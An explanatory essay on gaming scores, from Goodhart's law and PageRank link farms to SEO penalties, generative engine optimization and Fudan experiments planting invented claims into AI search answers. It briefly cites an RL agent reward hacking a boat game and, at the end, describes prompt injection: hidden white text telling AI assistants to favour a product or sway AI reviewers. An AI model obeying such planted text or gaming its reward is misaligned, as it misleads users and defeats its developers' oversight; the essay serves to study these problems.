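# How outsiders game rankings and scores, from web spam to AI reward models

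## What it means for an outsider to game a score

Gaming a score means raising it without a matching rise in the quality it stands for. Website owners have done this to search rankings, hotels to star ratings, borrowers to credit scores and universities to league tables. Since language models began to grade text, writers have gamed their grades too. In each case an outsider, someone who does not run the measure, has worked out what it rewards and provides it.

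Scoring involves three roles. The scorer sets the rules and computes the score, which is a number or rank based on features the scorer can observe. Search engines, rating agencies and AI developers are all scorers. The user relies on the score to make a decision, such as which link to click or which bond to buy, and so wants it to be accurate. The third party is a person or firm that doesn't run the score but is described by it or gains from it, and so wants it to be high. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when a bank computes its own credit scores and uses them to decide whom to lend to.

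Scorers use measures because they cannot see quality directly. *The Algorithm Game*, by the law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), starts with the choice facing anyone who has something scarce to hand out. They can treat all candidates alike, by lottery or queue, or try to tell them apart. To tell them apart, they must estimate some "key characteristic" that nobody can observe. A lender, for example, cares whether the borrower will repay, which has not happened yet. Even in drunk driving, where the instruments are good, the legal concern is impairment, but the police measure alcohol in the breath, which is closely related to impairment but not the same thing. Human judgment has the same limitation, since an interviewer who goes by instinct is also reading cues. Machines apply their rules more consistently, which Bambauer and Zarsky think makes them easier to game systematically.

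In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) add that assessments motivate people as well as measure them. An exam identifies the strongest students, but it also gives every student a reason to study. If no behaviour could change a score, nobody could game it, but it wouldn't motivate anyone either.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

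The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the definition of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the definition the central bank had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. His later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good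 measure."

Neither wording explains why the relationship fails, or how far. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, a score equals true quality plus random error, so picking the highest scores partly selects for lucky errors, and the winners turn out worse than their scores. This affects every imperfect measure, even if everyone behaves well. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a range where nobody had checked the relationship, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal variant, the scorer's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher changes the grades in the register without teaching the students anything. In the adversarial variant, somebody else with different goals breaks the link.

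This last mechanism is the one that matters for outsiders, and it has two forms. In one, the other party pursues its own goal, knowing which measure the scorer will use. Manheim and Garrabrant write the scorer's measure as M = G + X, where G is the scorer's goal and X is whatever else moves the measure. The other party sees M and then arranges for its own goal to be high wherever X is high. Suppose an employer wants skilled programmers and ranks applicants by skill plus the number of fashionable keywords on their CVs. A CV-writing firm fills its customers' CVs with keywords, so that the employer picks them when it hires from the top of the list. The keywords benefit the firm only because the employer selects on them. Manheim and Garrabrant tie this form to a law stated by the social scientist Donald Campbell, arguably before Goodhart. Campbell held that the more a society uses a number to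 make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

In the other form, the scorer creates the incentive. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Many rankings fall between the two forms. A search engine doesn't pay sites for reaching the top of its results, but the visitors it sends them are worth money.

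An adversary is harder to deal with than random error. With random error alone, the top-scoring candidate is still the best bet, though not as good as its score suggests. But if third parties are gaming the score, the candidates at the top of the list are the most likely to have been manipulated. Third parties can also exploit the other ways a score fails, for instance by pushing it into an extreme range where it was never reliable.

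### Gaming, improvement and break-ins

A third party can respond to a score without gaming it. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a wellness programme that estimates people's health from their food purchases and fitness trackers. A member who starts to exercise and eat well raises the estimate and also gets healthier. Another member games the programme by buying carrots, leaving them uneaten and strapping the tracker to the dog, which raises only the estimate. Gaming does not require lying, since the carrot purchase was real and correctly recorded.

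Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally distinguish gaming from improvement. Improvement changes both the prediction and the thing predicted, whereas gaming changes only the prediction. In their example, a software company favours applicants who have contributed code to open-source projects, and an applicant who hears of this contributes more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicant has improved. If good engineers merely tend to contribute, the applicant has gained a higher score but no skill. The applicant's behaviour and motive are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the company needs to know whether contributing causes skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably rewards improvement requires solving a causal problem of this kind.

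It is hard to say whether coaching for an exam counts as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan borrow a scale of seven kinds of test preparation from the education researcher Daniel Koretz: more effective work, more teaching, harder work, shifting effort towards what the test covers, aligning lessons with the test, coaching, and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three. Bambauer and Zarsky count crash courses for the SAT, the American college admissions test, as gaming, because the courses do little to prepare anyone for college. That seems right for tricks that help pupils gain marks by guessing. It is less clear for a pupil who knew the material but had never seen the format. An hour with a practice paper raises that pupil's score without adding any knowledge, but the higher score more accurately reflects what the pupil already knew.

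Whether an edit counts as gaming depends on which quality the score is meant to measure. Suppose a website owner rewrites a page to be clearer, purely to rank higher. If the search engine is meant to find useful pages, this is improvement whatever the motive, because readers gain from clarity. If it is meant to find accurate pages, the page has risen without becoming more accurate. Most real edits will be partly improvement and partly gaming, which is why the definition refers to a *matching* rise. The scorer normally chooses the quality, and Miller and colleagues concede that "gaming" often carries a moral judgment made from the scorer's point of view. Bambauer and Zarsky try to use the word neutrally, and their definition includes a household that takes out a credit card and pays it off only to build up a credit history.

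Gaming also differs from breaking into the scorer's computers. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker touches. An attacker may exploit a known rule with real actions, as the energy company Enron did when it timed maintenance to move electricity prices set by a known formula. An attacker may also supply false evidence, such as fake reviews, or take control of the system itself and alter its scoring rule, stored data or output. Only the last of these is hacking in the ordinary sense. The owner of a review site can stop a hacker from turning threes into fives in its database by securing the computers, but this doesn't stop people from gaming the site with invented reviews, which arrive through a form open to everyone. Hidden instructions in a document that a language model is to grade fall between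 gaming and hacking, because they are submitted through a permitted channel, like a fake review, but then take control of part of the scoring system.

### Outsiders and a system's own training

AI research on exploited scores is mostly about systems that exploit the scores their developers train them on. The standard example, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats, is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It was rewarded for hitting checkpoints, and it learned to circle endlessly, collecting them without finishing the race. No outsider was involved, since the developer both set the reward and ran the training that led the agent to exploit it.

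Two kinds of AI scorer, reward models and AI judges, are open to both over-optimization from within and gaming by third parties. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score AI outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts, answers or other models. Over-optimization from within happens when training drives a chatbot towards answers that its reward model overrates. A job applicant who words a CV to get a higher score from the AI judge that sorts applications is a third party gaming the scorer. The flaw in the scorer may be the same in both cases, but the developer can halt a training run and inspect everything that went into it, whereas applicants have their own interests, spend their own time and money, swap tips and adjust when the rule changes. A company that tunes its AI model to climb somebody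 else's leaderboard is also a third party, because it doesn't run the leaderboard.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws a further distinction for AI agents that also applies to people. In what it calls the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts effort towards whatever is evaluated, so a broader evaluation helps. In the Campbell regime, the agent's behaviour degrades the evaluation itself. The paper offers its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures. Third parties can also try to degrade an evaluation, for example by planting false reviews in the data from which a site learns what an honest review looks like.

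### A worked example

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 70 and passing is worth 30 units of money to an applicant. Each extra point costs 10 to earn by studying and 2 to gain by gaming. An applicant who stands at 64 needs six points. Studying would cost 60, twice what the pass is worth, so this applicant will not study. Gaming costs 12 and leaves a profit of 18. Gaming is profitable for anyone who needs fewer than fifteen points, and an applicant who needs exactly fifteen breaks even. Everyone at or above 55 therefore passes, so a pass now shows only that an applicant's real level is at least 55.

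Gaming has also driven out study. Without it, an applicant at 68 would have spent 20 to learn two points' worth of material and would have deserved the pass. When gaming costs only 4, that applicant games the test and learns nothing. If applicants' true levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the pass rate rises from 33% to 45%, and a third of those who pass are below the standard. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a fuller model, in which gaming may fail, and study may fail for applicants who start far below the threshold. People close to the threshold still choose gaming because it costs less, even though study would be certain to work for them. If the cost of study is low enough, some of those further away will study.

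The 2 in this example is the manipulation cost, which is what a third party pays to move the score by a given amount through gaming. The higher this cost, the less gaming lowers the standard. At 6 a point, gaming is worthwhile for five points at most, and a pass means "above 65". Penalties count towards the cost too. If gaming stays at 2 a point but carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 100, the fine adds 10 on average, and a pass means "above 60" instead of "above 55". Real costs per point are seldom constant. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who alter their data to sway a prediction. In one version, the cost grows with the square of the alteration, so people alter a feature with twice the weight by twice as much, which distorts the prediction four times as much.

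Fake identities can reduce the manipulation cost to almost nothing. These are accounts, sites or profiles that one party runs but the scorer counts as independent, and computer scientists call their use a Sybil attack. Suppose applicants earn one point per recommendation, and an invented recommender costs 0.1 to set up. An applicant who starts from zero can buy the 70 points needed to pass for 7. Everybody then passes, so a pass carries no information. Any score that adds up votes, links or reviews is vulnerable to this attack unless new identities are expensive or the scorer can spot the false ones.

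A scorer who sees only the scores may not notice any gaming. The jump in the pass rate from 33 to 45 looks the same as a stronger year of applicants. Telling the two apart requires ground truth, an observation of the real quality that comes later or takes more effort than the score. For the exam, it might be how well those who passed do their jobs a year later. For loans, banks commonly use default or late payment within a fixed period. This record is incomplete because a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, but it does find out about the loans it made. A search company has no set time at which it learns whether the page it ranked first was the best one.

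## Link farms, paid links and Google's PageRank

Early web search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them, which the pages' owners chose. Many owners filled their pages with search terms so that they would turn up in searches they had little to do with, a practice called keyword stuffing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that adds thousands of keywords to its home page in a colour that makes them invisible. The search engine indexes the hidden words, and people searching for other things land on the site. Some owners also put search terms into site names, because search engines gave words there extra weight. In one example from the paper, thousands of site names built from phrases about camera cases all lead to a single machine.

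In their 1998 paper on the Google prototype, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page complained that numerous companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Descriptive labels that site owners wrote for search engines had largely failed, because owners abused any text that visitors would not see.

Brin and Page wanted to use information about a page that its owner does not write. A link from another site is information of this kind. Somebody else decided to put it there, much as a scholar decides whom to cite. Simply counting links would still reward anyone who made a thousand empty pages and pointed them all at one site, so PageRank, the score that Brin and Page devised, weights each link by the score of the page it comes from. It also divides that weight among all the links on the page. On a web of N pages, the score of page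 i is

p(i) = (1 − c)/N + c × [the sum of p(j)/out(j) over all pages j that link to i]

where out(j) is the number of links on page j and c, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. Because the scores depend on one another, the computer starts from a guess and applies the formula to every page again and again until the numbers settle. (The 1998 paper omits the division by N, which changes the size of the scores but not their order.)

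The formula also describes a "random surfer" who, at each step, follows a random link on the current page with probability c and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there. The average page scores about 1/N, and a page with no links pointing to it scores only 0.15/N, its share of the random jumps.

### What a link farm gains

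Every page receives some score from PageRank's random jumps, even if no other page links to it, and anyone can create pages. A link farm is a group of pages that one party creates to pass their scores to a target page through links. It is a Sybil attack on PageRank, with web pages as the fake identities.

Suppose a spammer builds k farm pages, each with a single link, to the target. The target links back to all of them and to nothing else. Write t for the target's score, s for the score of each farm page, and L for whatever the target receives through links from outside. Each farm page gets its jumps plus an equal part of what the target passes on:

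s = (1 − c)/N + ct/k

The target gets its own jumps, the outside inflow and everything the farm pages pass on:

t = (1 − c)/N + L + cks

Putting the first equation into the second and collecting the terms in t gives

t = [L + (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N] / (1 − c²)

With c = 0.85, a thousand farm pages and no outside links, the target scores about 460/N, roughly 3,000 times as much as a page with no links in. Much of this comes from the target's links back to the farm, which keep the surfer circling through it. If the target linked nowhere, it would score only about 128/N. Each extra farm page adds the same amount, about 0.46/N.

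Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, derive the same formula, with cλ in place of L because they measure the inflow before damping. They also prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher PageRank. In the best farms, farm pages link only to the target, and no page links out of the farm.

They then asked what happens when spammers combine their farms. If every farm page links to both targets, each target gets the average of the two old scores, so the owner of the larger farm loses. It works better if the two targets link only to each other and drop the links back to their farm pages. By the paper's equation, two farms of 1,000 pages then score about 851/N each instead of 460/N. The combined score of all the pages stays the same, but some of it shifts from the farm pages to the targets. In an example with ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages,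 linking every target to every other raised all ten scores, and the smallest farm gained most. Linking the targets in a ring left the largest farm worse off than on its own, so its owner would do better to leave or to charge the others for staying.

The most effective link farms are also the easiest to spot. For example, farms built by software contain suspiciously many pages with the same number of links. A spammer can make the pattern irregular, but this lowers the score somewhat.

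### Link exchanges and the SearchKing lawsuit

One link from an outside page that scores 100/N and has ten outgoing links passes on 8.5/N, as much as 67 extra farm pages would. Site owners who couldn't earn such links could trade for them or buy them.

Even two unknown pages can raise their scores by swapping links. With no links to them, each scores 0.15/N, where N is the total number of pages. If each links only to the other, both rise to 1/N. In *Text links and PageRank*, a 2005 blog post, the Google engineer Matt Cutts advised against links "exchanged after out-of-the-blue emails". One reader replied by quoting an advertisement, found on Google, for a free link exchange with more than 125,000 members. But sites on the same subject also link to each other because their readers find it useful, and Gyöngyi and colleagues concede that these links are generally hard to distinguish from links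 swapped to raise rankings.

In 2002 a company called SearchKing began to broker links through its PR Ad Network, which placed clients' advertisements and links on sites that ranked highly on Google. Anyone could look up a page's PageRank with a free download from Google, and SearchKing based its prices on that score, as the law firm Pinsent Masons recounts. Google then lowered SearchKing's own PageRank, from seven to four according to SearchKing's chief executive, and the company sued.

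On 13 January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to restore the old rankings, and later that year it dismissed the case. According to Samson, in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, the court treated a PageRank as an opinion about a site's significance, which the First Amendment protects unless it is provably false. Google had admitted deliberately lowering the score below what its usual algorithm would have produced, but the court held that this did not make the score false and that Google owed no site a particular rank. On that reasoning, a search engine may decide how to punish gaming, and a site punished by mistake has little basis for a lawsuit.

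### TrustRank

Search companies also employed people to find spam and remove it, which was slow and expensive. Gyöngyi and colleagues, who worked at Stanford and Yahoo, proposed in 2004 to have experts inspect only a few sites and to let links carry their verdict to the rest. Their TrustRank algorithm assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. It works as follows:

1. Run PageRank with every link reversed, so that sites from which a surfer can reach many others score highly.
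2. Sort the sites by this score.
3. Have an expert inspect the sites at the top and keep the good ones as "seeds".
4. Give the seeds equal weights that add up to one, and every other site a weight of zero.
5. Run PageRank again, replacing the equal share 1/N in the first term with these weights.

The random surfer now jumps only to trusted sites. Brin and Page had mentioned a variant of this kind in 1998 and thought it could make deliberate manipulation nearly impossible. Farm pages no longer receive any score from random jumps, so the target's score no longer depends on how many farm pages there are. It becomes t = L/(1 − c²), where L is the trust that flows in from outside. A farm can still multiply that trust by about 3.6, but a farm of any size scores zero if no trust flows in.

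Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites in the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista. Some spammers' sites ranked near the top of the list of candidate seeds because they had copied the whole Open Directory, a large public list of websites, and so linked to every site in it. The team took the 25,000 best candidates, dropped those that no major web directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the rest and kept 178 as seeds.

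They then compared TrustRank with ordinary PageRank on a separate sample. Almost a fifth of the sites in the second-highest of 20 PageRank bands were spam, whereas the top five TrustRank bands held virtually none. One of the researchers did all the judging, which they acknowledged could bias the result, but the gap is large. A year later Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described a detector built on the same idea. It calculates PageRank once as usual and once with jumps only to known good pages, and flags sites that lose nearly all their score the second time. About 95% of the 25,000 sites it flagged were the targets of very large farms.

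TrustRank gives no trust to an honest new site that nobody links to, but gives plenty to a spam site if a good site links to it. Spammers can attract such links with a "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, that contain hidden links to the spam.

### Comment spam, nofollow and paid links

Blogs offered an easier way to get links from good sites, since anyone could post a comment with a link in it. On 18 January 2005, Google's *Preventing comment spam* introduced a tag, nofollow, for links that the search engine should give no credit. Blog software would automatically add the tag to every link a visitor left. Yahoo, MSN Search and most of the big makers of blog software supported the plan.

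In *rel="nofollow"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2005) hoped that denying spammers their reward would reduce comment spam, but he also passed on Mark Pilgrim's prediction that they would continue anyway in case they hit an undefended site. Posting a comment takes so little effort that even a tiny success rate makes it worthwhile. Pilgrim seems to have been right about the comments. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) reported that Google closed the comments on its own blog in January 2019. Nofollow did protect the ranking from links that carried it, but it also discarded the useful links that honest commenters left.

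Cutts soon wanted site owners to use nofollow for advertising as well. In a 2005 post, he complained that a student newspaper in Berkeley had six gambling links on its front page, which made it harder for search engines to identify which of its links were trustworthy. Google could detect many paid links, but sellers were learning to disguise them. One broker advised customers to replace headings such as "Sponsors" with "Related sites" or "Cool sites". Google responded by leaving a reputable seller's ranking alone but stopping its links from passing on PageRank.

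Hundreds of readers responded, many angrily. Some argued that people had sold links before Google existed, and that a site might sell links only to firms it had vetted and would recommend anyway. Cutts answered that people trust a friend's recommendation less once they learn that somebody paid for it. In *Selling links that pass PageRank*, in late 2007, he gave the more serious example of paid blog posts about a treatment for brain tumours. Some of the writers admitted that they had never heard of the treatment, and others misspelled its name or described a decades-old technique as new. These are good reasons to distrust paid links in general. They apply less to a seller who does vet its buyers, but a search engine cannot measure how much care went into a link and often cannot detect the payment.

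The best-known case came in February 2011, when David Segal reported in the New York Times that the American department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". An expert the newspaper consulted found links to Penney on more than 2,000 pages, many on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. Penney denied authorising the links and fired its search consultants. Google manually demoted the store, which fell from first place to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" in two hours.

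Penney sells dresses and bedding, so many searchers were probably content with what they found. Other decent sites have had bad links too. Microsoft researchers used web addresses from seven search marketing forums to uncover networks of spam links. According to Search Engine Journal's *Link Related Search Engine Algorithms*, 14.4% of the link spam they found belonged to sites that human raters judged to be high-quality. Demoting such a site deters others, but it can take a good result away from the user.

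### Penguin and attacks on rivals

The Microsoft researchers had gone to the forums because link statistics were becoming less useful for detecting spam. According to Search Engine Journal, Google began around 2004 to plot features such as the number of links per page and look for sites far from the main cluster. By 2010, spammers had made their links look much like anyone else's.

Google launched a filter, later known as Penguin, in April 2012. In *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Google said the filter would lower the rankings of sites that broke the company's guidelines, but declined to name the signals it used. The change noticeably affected about 3.1% of searches in English and 5% in Polish, a language with more spam. Cutts explained that swapping one tenth-placed result for another might not count as noticeable, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update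 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012). The article also said that Penguin mostly hit sites with many low-quality links pointing to them. A second version followed on 22 May 2013 and affected 2.3% of searches in American English, according to Cutts's *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (2013).

Penguin at first demoted whole sites and re-examined them only when Google refreshed its data, so an owner who removed every bad link still had to wait for the next refresh. Sites that Penguin demoted in October 2014 waited nearly two years for a chance to recover, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*. This was a heavy penalty for a business that depended on search traffic, and it was the same whether the owner had bought the links or a consultant had done so without telling them.

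Penalising sites for bad links also lets rivals harm them, because anyone can buy bad links and point them at a competitor. People in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of raising sites in search results, call this "negative SEO". One commenter on Cutts's 2005 post complained that a competitor did this to a client every year, just before the client's busiest season. From October 2012, site owners could use Google's disavow tool to send it a list of links to disregard. The commenter was already using the tool and resented the endless work.

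Google changed course on 23 September 2016, when Illyes, an analyst at the company, announced that Penguin would run continuously and would "devalue" spam instead of affecting the ranking of the whole site. Devaluing links protects innocent sites, but it also largely removes the penalty for spammers. That penalty had raised the manipulation cost, as the risk of a fine did in the exam example. Now a spammer whose links fail loses only the money spent on them and can try again.

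It is hard to say how common successful attacks on rivals have been. Search Engine Journal reports that Illyes examined hundreds of complaints and found none in which the bad links had caused the damage. He works for Google, and outsiders cannot repeat the check because they can't see which links Google ignores. Still, a drop in rank has many possible causes, and an owner who finds strange links after a drop will naturally blame them. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google said in May 2024 that it would eventually remove the disavow tool. This suggests that Google thinks owners no longer need it.

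### Private networks, expired domains and rented reputations

Spammers who wanted to avoid Penguin needed links that looked independent. A private blog network is a link farm built to provide them. One owner runs many blogs with different designs, hosting companies and registered names, fills them with passable articles and slips in links to the sites being promoted. These links raise PageRank in the same way as those from any other link farm, but each blog needs its own domain registration, hosting and articles.

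Expired domains make such a network stronger. When an owner forgets to renew a domain, other people's links to the old site often remain, and whoever buys the domain inherits them. The buyer thus gets the formula's L without having to persuade anyone. Practical Ecommerce explains that buyers either publish new material on the domain or redirect its visitors to another site.

In March 2024 Google (2024) added three practices to its spam policies:

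- expired domain abuse, such as a casino site on a domain that used to belong to a school
- scaled content abuse, which means producing pages in bulk to raise rankings, whether or not AI writes them
- site reputation abuse, in which an established site carries outsiders' pages that exploit its ranking, as when a news site hosts a coupon section that another firm runs

Google began enforcing the third rule in early May, a few days after Forbes had taken down its coupon directory. In November 2024 it closed an obvious loophole, so that hosts could no longer escape the rule by showing that they had helped produce or supervise the pages. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) also says that moving the offending pages to a new domain with no reputation is unlikely to cause trouble, but moving them to another established site may break the rule again.

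Publishers objected that carrying a partner's content is an ordinary way to earn money. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under this policy. The rule on expired domains was still in force in August 2026, when Google defined the offence as buying a domain and reusing it primarily to manipulate rankings, with content of little or no value to users. Applying that definition requires judging the buyer's motive and the content's quality, neither of which can be determined from a graph of links.

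### How much links count today, and whether results have worsened

Google has never published the weight it gives to links, and even the internal documents that leaked in 2024 list ranking features without their weights. Its public remarks suggest that the weight has fallen. In 2016 Illyes named PageRank as one of more than 200 signals, alongside the words on a page, its freshness and the searcher's region. At a conference in 2023 he said that links had not been among the top three signals for some time, and in 2024 that Google needed very few links to rank a page. Google benefits if people believe this, because site owners who think links hardly matter will not buy them. But one would also expect Google to rely less on links after two decades in which people made them less informative by selling, swapping and spamming them.

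Google's figures do not show whether search results as a whole have got worse. Google said that Penguin noticeably affected 3.1% of searches, but that figure measures how much the results changed, not whether they improved. People have complained about the results for as long as there has been spam. In February 2011, Weintraub (2011) asked in *What ever happened to PageRank?* why sites that copied articles often outranked the originals when nobody would willingly link to a copy. This was a columnist's impression and was not based on a count.

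In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff and colleagues tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of the review pages on the web contained affiliate links, which pay the writer a commission on sales, but most of the pages the search engines returned did. Pages with more affiliate links also tended to have simpler text. Google's updates noticeably reduced the spam, though mostly for a short time, and its results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. The study covers only one kind of search, which attracts people who earn commissions, and has no comparable data from before Penguin.

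## Content written to steer AI search answers

AI search tools such as Perplexity, ChatGPT Search and Google's AI Overviews read web pages and write an answer with a few citations. A user may still click the fifth link in a list of search results, but can't click a page that the answer leaves out. Publishers therefore try to get their pages cited, or at least their claims repeated. This is usually called generative engine optimization (GEO), and it covers both changing a page and choosing where to publish it.

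### How a page gets into an answer

The details differ between companies, but most tools work through the same steps:

1. **Decide whether to search.** The tool may answer from what the model learned in training, and publishers have little say in this.
2. **Retrieve.** The tool turns the question into search queries and fetches candidate pages. Ordinary search engine optimisation helps here, and so does publishing on a site that the tool often draws on.
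3. **Rerank.** A second program scores the candidates and keeps the best few. A page that closely matches the question has an advantage.
4. **Write.** A language model reads the remaining pages and composes the answer. The publisher's own words are now part of the model's input, so quotations, figures, sales talk and even hidden commands can affect what it writes.
5. **Cite.** The tool attaches links to its sentences. It may cite a page without using much of it, or use a page without citing it.

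Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, expresses the chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Suppose a tool searches for every question and cites a page 60% of the times it retrieves it. If it retrieves the page for one question in fifty, it cites the page in 1.2% of its answers. A rewrite that raises the 60% to 72% but makes the page a quarter less likely to be retrieved lowers that share to 1.08%.

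### What "up to 40%" measured

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in 2023. For each of 10,000 queries, they gave the top five Google results to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, and had it write an answer. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and measured its visibility as the share of the answer's words attributed to it, giving less weight to words further down. According to Martinez, that share was 19.3% before rewriting, 27.2% with added quotations, 25.2% with added statistics, and 17.7% with keyword stuffing.

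The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative gain of 41%, and marketers have used it to promise that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%". Visibility here means a page's weighted share of the answer, not traffic. The model was given all five pages, so the experiment did not test whether a rewrite helps a page to be found. It also had no readers to click on links, and the weighting is based on an assumption that people pay most attention to the start of an answer. The five shares add up to 100%, so one page gains at the expense of the others. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references, the page in fifth place gained 115% and the page in first place lost 30%.

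Later tests were less encouraging. In C-SEO Bench, a 2025 comparison that Martinez describes, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject area produced a significant gain, and gains shrank as more publishers adopted the same technique. SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test bed, restores the retrieval and reranking steps. In its tests, optimising a page's body text made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and about 6% less likely to be cited.

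Evidence on traffic is even scarcer. After one website optimised some of its pages, visits to them from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to its other pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. In a statistical model that allowed for this growth, the estimated effect of optimisation was a 1.8-fold increase, though a placebo check suggested that this could be due to chance.

Martinez concludes that a page can change an AI search tool's answer once the tool has retrieved it. But none of the techniques in the survey, which covers work up to July 2026, had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether a page gets found, or on clicks and sales.

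### The Fudan field experiments

In March and April 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran experiments on live products in which the search systems had to find the content themselves (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). They first put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms, four English-language and six Chinese, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 web domains. The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 20.5% of citations on DeepSeek, the least concentrated platform, and 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin. Many of these domains let the public publish. The team tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both.

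Next they invented a "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to prevent cavitation in spacecraft fuel tanks, and posted an article about it on each of nine sites that the AI platforms often cited. They did the same for an opinion (that AI will replace junior programmers) and an invented keyboard. Each article contained made-up names and figures so the team could recognise its claims in an answer. Eight of the ten platforms cited the protocol within seven days.

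| Topic | Platforms that cited it | Answers citing an article* | Answers repeating a planted detail* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

*Counting starts on the day a platform first cited an article on the topic. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

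To check that the protocol was not a lucky choice, Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show. They published three posts on each and asked all ten platforms about them every day for a week. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. Answers drew on the posts for nine topics but not for the tenth, an aroma storage box, apparently because the platforms misread its name. DeepSeek never cited any of the posts, and even the most successful topic reached only eight platforms.

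The choice of site mattered a great deal. In five matched pairs of articles about obscure travel destinations, the one on the frequently cited site always showed up first. The best result on a rarely cited site took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations within a week. Publishing on an established site takes advantage of its reputation, much as link spammers took advantage of expired domains. The team deleted the original 27 articles after eleven days, but four days later Doubao, an assistant made by TikTok's owner ByteDance, was still citing the protocol.

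They also paid a GEO vendor only $14 to promote "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography", an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its planted details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

This only partly answers Martinez's doubts. Commercial AI search products found new pages without anyone handing them to the model, which most earlier experiments could not show. But nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so a tool that searched for it had little else to cite. A company that wants its keyboard recommended must compete with thousands of other pages, and planted claims rarely made it into answers about keyboards or programmers' jobs. The longest experiment lasted 15 days and none measured clicks, so a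 lasting advantage on a contested subject remains unproven. An uncontested subject may be enough for a swindler, though, because nobody else has described the invented supplement or investment scheme that a customer looks up by name.

### Prompt injection and persuasive text

The Fudan articles contained false claims but no instructions to the model. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that a language model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) explains that this method blurs the distinction between instructions and data. The model receives the user's question and the retrieved pages together as text, so it may obey a sentence on a web page as if the user had written it. A shop could add a line in white lettering that tells AI assistants to recommend its product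 first. Some researchers have hidden similar lines in manuscripts to sway AI peer reviewers.

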